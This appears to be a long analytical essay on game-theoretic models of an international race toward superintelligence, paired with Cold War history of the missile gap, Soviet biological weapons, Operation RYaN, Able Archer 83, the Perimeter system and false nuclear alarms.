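The usual argument against stopping AI development is that if one country doesn't build AI, another will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, points out that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. The post rejects that description. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much each side fears a catastrophe.

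In an example with invented numbers, a state values racing alone at 10, mutual restraint at 6, mutual racing at 3 and restraint alone at 0. These payoffs give a prisoner's dilemma. By racing, a state gets 10 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if its rival races.

The model can also include a 15% chance, whenever either state races, of a disaster in which each state loses C. Each state's expected loss from this risk is 0.15C, even if only one of them races. The table shows the payoffs without the risk, and with it when C is 40.

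| Outcome for one state | No shared danger | C = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 10 | 4 |
| Both restrain themselves | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 3 | −3 |
| It restrains itself alone | 0 | −6 |

When C is 40, a side is no longer better off racing against a restrained rival. This is true whenever 10 − 0.15C is less than 6, which means C is above about 27. Above that value, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and racing if the other races. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

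Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. If its rival is racing, a state that stops loses 3 points of advantage and still faces the same 15% risk, so the equilibrium holds however large C becomes. Two governments could therefore keep racing even if both were terrified of superintelligence and knew that the race was a mistake.

A state in a stag hunt has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if that probability is above 3/(0.15C − 1). When C is only just above the threshold, a state has to be almost certain that its rival will hold back. It needs 60% confidence when C is 40, and about 21% when C is 100. Greater fear therefore makes restraint easier, because a state needs less confidence in its rival.

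But this fear can prevent a race only if both states share it. If Beijing puts C at 100 and Washington puts it at 10, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing's best reply is to race as well. Even if Washington does share the fear, both may race if Beijing wrongly believes otherwise.

Richardson's equation can produce a similar tipping point. Two states might feel goodwill rather than grievance (g = −5) but react strongly to each other's arms (k = 1.5 and a = 1). They will disarm if both start with 9 units of arms and race without limit if both start with 11, even though their feelings about each other are the same in both cases.

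Two RAND papers model the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less weight to reducing risk. If the value of being first outweighs the perceived risks, both are likely to speed up. If the risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that both countries have the same information and see the same risks, so it leaves out the case where one government is not convinced of the dangers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses a series of games and finds that conditions for cooperation can appear once the players take account of risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of the technology.

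### Enmity and knowledge of rivals

A government usually has to decide how much testing to skip, and rarely has to choose between racing at full speed and stopping. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the decision about testing. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

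A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The losers' payoff from a safe success depends on enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

In the model, fear and greed can produce the same level of enmity. A state that expects its rival to use superior AI to conquer it has an enmity near 1, but so might a state that wants to conquer others and finds coming second intolerable. Both would skimp on safety to the same degree, so an observer can infer from a reckless programme that a state cares intensely about winning, but can't infer its motive.

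Lower enmity always reduces the danger in this model, while information about capabilities can increase it. For two teams with a maximum capability of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

When the teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take large risks. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' has no reason to think it is nearly tied or far behind, so it takes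 a more moderate risk.

More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. When teams are fully hostile and no team knows anyone's capability, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%. The risk falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting. For two fully hostile teams, doubling the maximum capability to 2 lowers the risk from 67% to 42% if everyone's capability is public, and from 50% to zero if no team knows anyone's capability.

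The finding about information depends on an assumption that even a tiny lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this assumption with a race in which luck also matters. A setting called decisiveness controls how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader about a 52% chance when decisiveness is 1 and a 73% chance when it is 10. The paper finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more.

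They also find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except when decisiveness is high. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close may abandon safety to get ahead. Ignorance worsened the race to build the atomic bomb, for example. American scientists feared that Germany was close to a bomb, and Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing to help if he had known the Germans would fail.

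This bears on Sarah Kreps's argument for a faster, more open race. Openness should help if AI progress is uncertain and a small lead is worth little. But many people who want to race think that even a small lead in superintelligence would be decisive, and if they are right, openness could make the end of the race more dangerous.

A government that is behind also has to decide whether to deploy a technology before it knows how to make it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of this choice by AI governance researchers, finds that when hostility is moderate, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The result is different for highly hostile competitors.

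### The argument that racing is a trust dilemma

Some people who want the United States to race accept that superintelligence is dangerous but think that no rival would hold back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to answer them using their own assumptions. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care most about survival, then ask whether racing still makes sense.

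They argue that it doesn't, for three reasons. A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has good reason to launch a preventive attack. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if its makers lost control. And the few people who controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup far easier.

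Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning the race alone is worth much less than mutual restraint. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but only the values given here fit their argument.) A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine. They call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt, and infer that even inspections that are far from perfect could prevent a race.

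They also describe a case in which a government would build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the US government thinks there is a 10% chance it would lose control of a system it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If a Chinese system would be as bad for the United States as losing control, building carries a 10% risk and not building carries a 20% risk. A government that cares only about national survival will therefore build, even if its 10% risk is a risk of human extinction. Inspections that brought the chance of China building a system below 10% would reverse the decision.

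The paper is a good reply to anyone who assumes both that superintelligence would be decisive and that states merely want to be safe. It is less persuasive as a description of actual governments, because its conclusion depends heavily on the low value it assigns to racing while the other state holds back. If a president thinks winning is worth 12 instead of 2, the trust dilemma turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. A greedy state would probably value winning more than a security-seeking one would, but Katzke and Futerman exclude greedy states by assumption, so their model can't help establish whether Beijing or Washington is greedy.

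### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before states preferred a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either races or pauses. Four variables determine what they do:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard, which is 0 when they are level
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0, when the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, when the winner takes everything
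- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the outcome of the race depend less on who is ahead

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses has no chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing one in which both states lose C. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, though the median estimate for extinction itself is often about 5%. The surveys are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't justify choosing 15% over 5% or 30%.

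The model produces four "worlds". In *Preemption* both states race, because each fears its rival's victory more than a catastrophe. In *Trust* each will pause if the other does, as in a stag hunt. In *Safe Harmony* both pause without needing reassurance. In *Subversion* the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

The boundaries between these worlds come from two formulas in the paper's appendix. Let s be the safety level of a racing state, 0.85, and let B be (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much speed it gains by cutting corners. Let P be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state will pause in response to a pause if C is at least

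W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

It will pause even against a racing rival if C is at least

sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with σ = 0.1, P is 0.5 and B is 1.5, and the formulas give thresholds of about 1.59 and 8.86. Below 1.59, both states race. Between the two thresholds, they are in the Trust world. Above 8.86, each state pauses whatever the other does.

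Racing against an equal rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, so that C is 1, racing is worth 0.57 and pausing 0.50, so the state races. If C is 5, racing is worth only 0.08, so the state pauses. But if C is 5 and the rival is already racing, pausing is worth −0.43 and racing about −0.33, so the state races too. When C is 5 and the state doesn't know what its rival will do, it should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 20% likely to pause.

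When C is 10, the state pauses even if its rival races. That couldn't happen in the simpler game above, because one state stopping alone never reduced the danger. Here, a state that pauses might still win, and if it does there is no catastrophe. Pausing alone therefore lowers the total risk from 15% to about 12%, and when C is large enough, that small reduction is worth more than the lost advantage.

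If the capability gap is 0.2 and nothing else changes, the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. With a C of 2, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard will race, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This is the Subversion world, and it is a problem for Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety work, because the leader's pause gives a less frightened rival a better chance of winning. The laggard joins the pause only when C is above about 3.6.

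The results are sensitive to the assumptions. For evenly matched states, the formulas give the following thresholds for C:

| Assumptions | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% risk from racing | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 30% risk from racing | 0.6 | 21.3 |

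A smaller prize or a more uncertain race makes pausing easier, whether the rival pauses or races. Changing the risk has a mixed effect because the model uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. At 30% risk, a state needs little fear to match a rival's pause but a great deal to pause alone, since a racing rival would almost certainly beat it. The model can't represent dangerous shortcuts that save very little time, though these may exist in reality.

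A more basic problem is that what the paper calls a moratorium is an agreement to develop superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety. When both states pause in the equations, one of them still wins the race and gets a safe superintelligence. Under a true moratorium, nobody would get superintelligence while it lasted, and a state might value that more or less than an even chance of winning safely.

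Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters from AI researchers, polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. This is decent evidence that more people are worried, but the decision depends on what a few leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has declared its aim of "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human goals. They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

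### From superintelligence to drones

Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these games. Modellers choose them, and modest changes can turn one game into another. It is also hard to infer the game from how states behave. Two states that are racing may be in a prisoner's dilemma, or they may be in a stag hunt and distrust each other, and an observer would see the same arms production in either case. As with Richardson's equation, the observer would learn more if one side verifiably stopped, since a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would take advantage of this and a rival in a stag hunt would stop too. But stopping could leave a government at a serious disadvantage if its rival took advantage.

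The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American parties play their own game over elections every four years, which can favour decisions that harm the country in the long run. For example, a president who believes that C is 40 but ignores the half of the danger expected to fall on later administrations will act as if C were 20. That is below the simpler game's threshold of 27, so the country will race even though mutual restraint would serve it better in the long run.

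Most of this work concerns superintelligence, and the results may not carry over to drones or targeting software, partly because different technologies harm different people when they fail. The next table uses the earlier payoffs of 10, 6, 3 and 0, and a 15% chance of a loss of 30.

| Kind of danger | Possible example | What each state does |
|---|---|---|
| One racer is enough to endanger both, and a second adds no risk | An uncontrolled superintelligence | Restrains itself only if it trusts its rival to do so |
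| Each racer adds its own 15% risk to both | Warning software that could start a war by mistake | Restrains itself whatever its rival does |
| Only the state that races bears the loss | A drone swarm that attacks its own side's troops | Restrains itself whatever its rival does |

A general who fears that a drone will attack friendly troops has a reason to keep it out of service even if the enemy deploys one and there is no treaty. In the simple game, by contrast, a state can't protect itself from superintelligence by stopping alone. Fear of losing control could therefore restrain ordinary military AI more easily than it restrains a race to superintelligence, provided that the expected loss is large enough. Often the loss will be too small. For example, a government will buy a targeting program that sometimes kills a few of its own soldiers if the program also wins battles.

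Governments buy drones and software every year and can react to what a rival bought the year before, so military purchases also differ from a single race with one winner. This can make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 10, 6, 3 and 0 and no catastrophe, a state that cheats gains 4 points once and then loses 3 in every later round if its rival responds by racing permanently. Cheating brings no net gain if the state values each round at least 57% as much as the one before. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, this threshold rises to about 76%. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter a state that expects to win superintelligence and dominate the world, because that state expects no later rounds.

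Detection is likely to be slow for software. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about monitoring a superintelligence project because it would currently need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because inspectors can't easily tell military software from civilian. They suggest separate agreements for autonomous drones and automated cyberwarfare. Those agreements couldn't rely on satellites in the same way, because a drone that needs a human operator may look exactly like one that doesn't.

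## Past arms races and false alarms

Modellers have to assume what each state wants, but historians can sometimes find out, because some governments have since opened their files or held inquiries. But most Soviet files on nuclear warning remain closed, so much of the evidence comes from American, East German and Czechoslovak documents and from interviews with retired officers.

### The missile gap

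In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that Moscow could have 500 ICBMs in service sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The United States had none yet, and its test launches were failing in public. Politicians began to talk of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

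In February 1960, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the number at 10 to 25, and they later lowered it again, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), an internal review. They concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their unwieldy first ICBMs and to continue developing a better model. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the gap favoured the United States.

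Khrushchev had helped create the illusion. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of the episode by Bird and Bird, describes another source of error. Each armed service supplied its own estimate, knowing that the Soviet threat would affect its share of the defence budget. For mid-1961 the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected about 50, and the CIA's figure was in between. Fifty was closest to the truth, but that doesn't prove the Army and Navy had better evidence, since a low number also served their budget interests.

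The analysts knew they had little evidence. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the CIA's estimates, drafted a briefing note in February 1961 that described the evidence on production and deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but the threat seemed too serious to leave them out. An interagency group of missile analysts had reported in April 1960 that it could find only one operational ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam. The official estimates stayed high because their drafters held that the lack of evidence didn't rule out deployment.

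Whether that was reasonable depends on how likely the Americans were to see the missiles if they existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance of a large Soviet force, which would occupy 20 sites scattered at random. If spy planes have photographed a tenth of the country and found nothing, the chance that they would have missed all 20 sites of such a force is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The probability of a large force then falls from 50% to 11%. But if the Soviets hid their sites so well that the photographs would miss a large force 90% of the time, it falls only to 47%.

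In August 1960, the first successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles, and by September satellite photographs had confirmed it.

By then Washington had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. It went on to build a large lead, so Khrushchev's bluff had helped to deepen the inferiority it concealed. Many historians think he put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for that lead. He had both an aggressive reason to exaggerate his strength, to win concessions over Berlin, and a defensive one, to discourage an attack while he was weak. Washington could count his missiles from satellite photographs, but could not tell from them which reason mattered more.

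### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Khrushchev's bluff made Americans fear Soviet weapons that did not exist. In the 1970s, Soviet belief in nonexistent American weapons helped to sustain a Soviet weapons programme.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, then secretly expanded its own work. Much of it took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he inspected American sites and found no weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, wrote that the FBI had encouraged the Soviet belief in American cheating by using double agents to feed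 Moscow false reports of secret biological weapons work, apparently to make the Soviet Union waste money.

The programme had other causes besides fear. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons for decades before the convention, and generals did not want to give them up. Leading biologists wanted money for modern genetics, which Stalin's government had suppressed, and could get it by promising new weapons. People whose careers depended on the programme also had an incentive to believe the Americans were cheating.

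The secret began to come out in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it, and in 1991 the two sides began visiting each other's laboratories. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered an end to the work. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, so outsiders still can't be sure how completely the work stopped.

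The Soviet Union violated the convention it had signed. Its signature was weak evidence of good intent because the convention had no inspections, so a government that planned to cheat could sign as easily as one that planned to comply. Discovering the violation in 1980 would not have proved that the Soviet Union planned to attack. The cheating gave it a capacity for mass killing, but some of the people responsible thought they were catching up.

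### Operation RYaN

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began looking for ways to predict an American surprise attack. The effort became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad were to watch for signs of preparation, while a computer model compared the strength of the two sides.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board for the first President Bush, describes a KGB model that measured Soviet power against American power. The model held about 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. It set American power at 100. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40, and by 1984 its score had reportedly dropped to 45. The KGB sent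 the results each month to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. Nearly all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the Advisory Board suspected that they found a number more convincing than an argument.

The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, although it had been well ahead in 1961 and had not attacked. The computer could therefore calculate correctly and still mislead its users about American intentions. A modern decision-support system that estimates the chance of an enemy attack could have the same flaw, and its users might find it harder to spot if the system had learned the assumption from data.

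The weakness that worried Moscow was real. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about 1,500 of the 6,100 nuclear warheads their war plans required. That shortfall would have alarmed a leader concerned with carrying out those plans, but 1,500 warheads should have reassured one concerned with deterring an American attack.

Historians dispute how much of RYaN was working by 1983. The Advisory Board reported that the KGB had put the model into service in 1979. But Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, uses East German intelligence files to argue that RYaN was a study project until 1984 and may never have become fully operational. One of those files, *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), is a report by Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief. He recorded that the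 KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYaN but had created its central division only in July 1984, and that the list of warning signs was still changing. A visiting KGB general worried that a large number of signs could deceive analysts, and warned that such computer projects might never work.

Wolf's note is strong evidence because he wrote it at the time for his own colleagues and had no reason to play the system down. It doesn't rule out an earlier model, and KGB headquarters had been sending its officers abroad to look for signs of attack since about 1981. But the note makes it hard to believe that a computer frightened Soviet leaders into a crisis in November 1983. Even the Advisory Board admitted that it didn't know how much the model influenced the Politburo, and it found no link between the model and any military plan.

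American agencies may have accidentally increased Soviet fears. The FBI noted that some double agents had handed over material that could suggest the United States was able and willing to strike first. Nobody connected these operations to the Soviet search for signs of an attack.

### Able Archer 83

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. It was more realistic than usual that year. NATO had changed its procedures and message formats, and the exercise messages moved imaginary forces up through the alert levels. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that 170 flights under radio silence had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe during the wider manoeuvres that autumn.

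On 2 November Soviet commanders put their fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany on heightened alert. They ordered regiments to arm one squadron each for take-off within thirty minutes, which would have meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied to every regiment. One squadron got permission to fly without its jamming pod because of an unexpected weight problem, and American analysts inferred that it was loading a combination of weapons it had never carried before. An American intelligence report of 2 December, three weeks after the exercise, described another Soviet air force that had gone on alert and made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

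Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, knew only about the alert in East Germany. When his commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces, Perroots advised him to watch and wait, and the exercise ended without incident. In 1989 Perroots wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known the rest. His account appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021), part of an official history. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, the department has since deleted 15 pages on Able Archer from that history.

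Miles (2021) argues in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that the world was never close to war. East German military intelligence knew the script of NATO's Able Archer exercise in advance and reported that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. The Czechoslovak report on the exercise was barely over a page long. Several Soviet generals later told interviewers that nobody had expected an attack. One said that they had listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order. Miles also repeats a point American analysts made in 1984, that a government expecting nuclear war would have alerted far more than a few air units.

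Other evidence points to real fear. The Advisory Board, which had access to secret American and British files and conducted more than 75 interviews, had little doubt that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets. It thought at least some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. The National Security Archive cites a confidential Soviet General Staff article from February 1984, which described NATO's exercises the year before as hard to distinguish from preparations for large-scale aggression. The article is useful because a Soviet officer wrote it for other officers, though a military journal also has an interest in making the enemy look dangerous.

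Each side's best evidence has gaps. Retired generals may not want to admit that they panicked, and Moscow may not have shared its worst fears with its allies. The intercepted orders show that aircraft were getting ready, but not what anyone in the Kremlin believed. The *Editorial Note* concludes that the reason for the Soviet reaction remains unclear, and the published evidence supports that conclusion. Soviet leaders do seem to have feared becoming vulnerable, but there is no good evidence that they came close to ordering a launch. Jack Matlock, the White House's Soviet specialist, wrote in January 1984 that they were very nervous about the balance of power five to ten years ahead but not very nervous about an immediate clash.

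The more plausible danger was that each side's precautions would prompt more from the other. If Perroots had recommended an alert, Soviet commanders who were unsure about the exercise would have seen real American aircraft getting ready. Two CIA officials who reviewed his account thought that another officer in his position might have recommended one, with "serious escalatory consequences". The Advisory Board concluded that the officers in charge acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". A program that matched each enemy alert would have followed a more defensible rule than Perroots did, but the result would probably have been worse.

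### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared that an attack would kill them before they could order retaliation. Probably no more than three people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and they might have had ten minutes or less to do it. New American Pershing II missiles in West Germany seemed to shorten the warning to about eight minutes. Soviet planners believed these missiles could fly 2,500 kilometres and reach Moscow, though their actual range was 1,800. The leaders were old and ill, and three died in office between November 1982 and March 1985. Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, hinted in print that such leaders might not decide in time.

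The Soviet answer was Perimeter, which engineers first tested in full in 1984. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* calls it "fail-deadly" because it would order a launch automatically or semi-automatically if an attack destroyed the normal chain of command. In the version its developers later described, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the General Staff went dead, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. Command rockets would then fly over the country, broadcasting the launch order to the missile forces.

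WarfareSims' blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes *Wired* interviews in which two of Perimeter's developers said the system was supposed to restrain Soviet leaders. A general secretary who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to find out whether a warning was real, instead of launching at once for fear of losing his missiles. But an American who discovered Perimeter in 1985 could easily have taken it for a preparation to fight and win a nuclear war.

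People who build a doomsday machine have an interest in describing it as a safety device, but Moscow's secrecy about Perimeter supports that description. A secret system can't deter a foreign enemy, though it can reassure the leaders who know about it. This evidence is modest, because Soviet officials also kept a great deal secret out of habit.

The United States had faced the same problem earlier and had delegated the decision to people. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Both governments wanted to make retaliation certain, and they accepted a higher risk that someone would launch without a leader's decision because they feared their rival more than they feared losing control. Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to launch on a false alarm while adding a new way for a war to start by mistake. Nobody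 outside the Russian government has enough information to say which effect was larger.

### When the warning is wrong

The Soviet Union had also responded to its vulnerability by launching satellites to detect American missiles, and by 1983 these covered all the American ICBM fields. That September they signaled that five missiles were on their way. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction, though he later admitted he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false. He explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

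American systems had failed in a similar way. On 9 November 1979 computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, displayed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

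Unlike the officers in these two cases, the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq and Kuwait in 2003 often had neither other sensors to consult nor a few minutes to think. In March a Patriot shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, the Tornado's identification signal had not got through, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Two days later another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. In April a Patriot tracking a non-existent ballistic missile shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

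| Incident | What the system reported | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | A mass Soviet missile attack | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Alert called off within minutes |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Five American missiles | Ground radar showed nothing | Officer reported a malfunction |
| Patriot, March 2003 | An incoming anti-radar missile | Aircraft's identification signal failed | Two British airmen dead |
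| Patriot, April 2003 | An incoming ballistic missile | None in time | One American pilot dead |

A Pentagon advisory panel found in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. The batteries had also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of the eleven things they shot at or hit were friendly aircraft. Two losses in the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew is still a very low error rate. A system that tracks thousands of friendly aircraft and very few enemies can identify almost all of them correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires.

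The same arithmetic applies to nuclear warning, and it shows how fear of a rival can make a harmless error dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If an officer puts the chance of an attack on a given day at one in a million, an alarm raises that to about 1%. If a tense year has convinced the officer that the daily chance is one in a thousand, the same alarm raises it to 91%. If a radar that also detects 99% of attacks then shows nothing, the chance falls to 9%, provided the two systems fail independently and there is time to wait for the radar.

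A government that overestimates its rival's hostility is more likely to believe a false alarm from its own warning systems. This is one way fear of an enemy and loss of control reinforce each other. At the time of the 1979 false alarm, relations were worsening but there was no crisis, so the Americans had little reason to expect a surprise attack. Petrov's alarm, however, came less than a month after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

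AI could improve these odds by combining more sensors and catching errors that tired crews would miss. It could also remove the delay that gave people time to check. If an army installs the same software in every battery, the batteries are likely to make the same mistake, so checking one against another gives little protection.

### Limits of the historical analogy

If one of the Cold War's false alarms had led to nuclear war, there might be no historians left to study it. Even without this selection effect, the sample would be small. Suppose a country has lived through ten serious nuclear alarms, each with the same independent risk of war. That record is statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 26% per alarm, since even at that level the country would have had about a 5% chance of getting through all ten. The peaceful outcomes of the 1979 and 1983 false alarms are therefore weak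 evidence that people will usually catch such errors.

The record of smaller disasters is less reassuring, and it is free of this bias because people survive to investigate them whatever the crew decides. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed 290 people, though the ship's computer correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing. The Patriot shootings are also part of this record. None of these incidents started a larger war, but the victims' governments had time to decide how to respond.

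The cases in this section also overrepresent misunderstanding. Some states really were aggressive, and Germany in the 1930s is the clearest example. Hitler defended rearmament as a security measure, complaining that other countries had failed to disarm, but in November 1937 he told his military chiefs in private that he meant to take territory by force. British leaders who treated his demands as limited grievances underestimated his aims until March 1939, when he seized the Czech lands six months after promising that he had no more territorial demands in Europe. The British also overestimated how much damage German bombers could do in 1938, which made them more willing to give way.

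Soviet officers had reason to worry in November 1983 that an exercise might conceal an attack. Egypt used an exercise in 1973 to hide its preparations to attack Israel, and Israeli intelligence chiefs explained the movements away. Russia said its troops near Ukraine in early 2022 were taking part in exercises, and several European governments doubted American warnings until the invasion began. Assuming that the rival was acting out of fear would have been a mistake in both cases, though assuming hostile intent might have been a mistake in 1983.

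Military AI is also harder to observe than missiles were. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present AI race with the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and calls for a new détente built on AI arms control. The two races are similar in their speed and lack of rules, but the missile gap closed because satellites could photograph the large fixed sites that ICBMs needed. A military AI program can run on ordinary computers, so failing to see one is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist.

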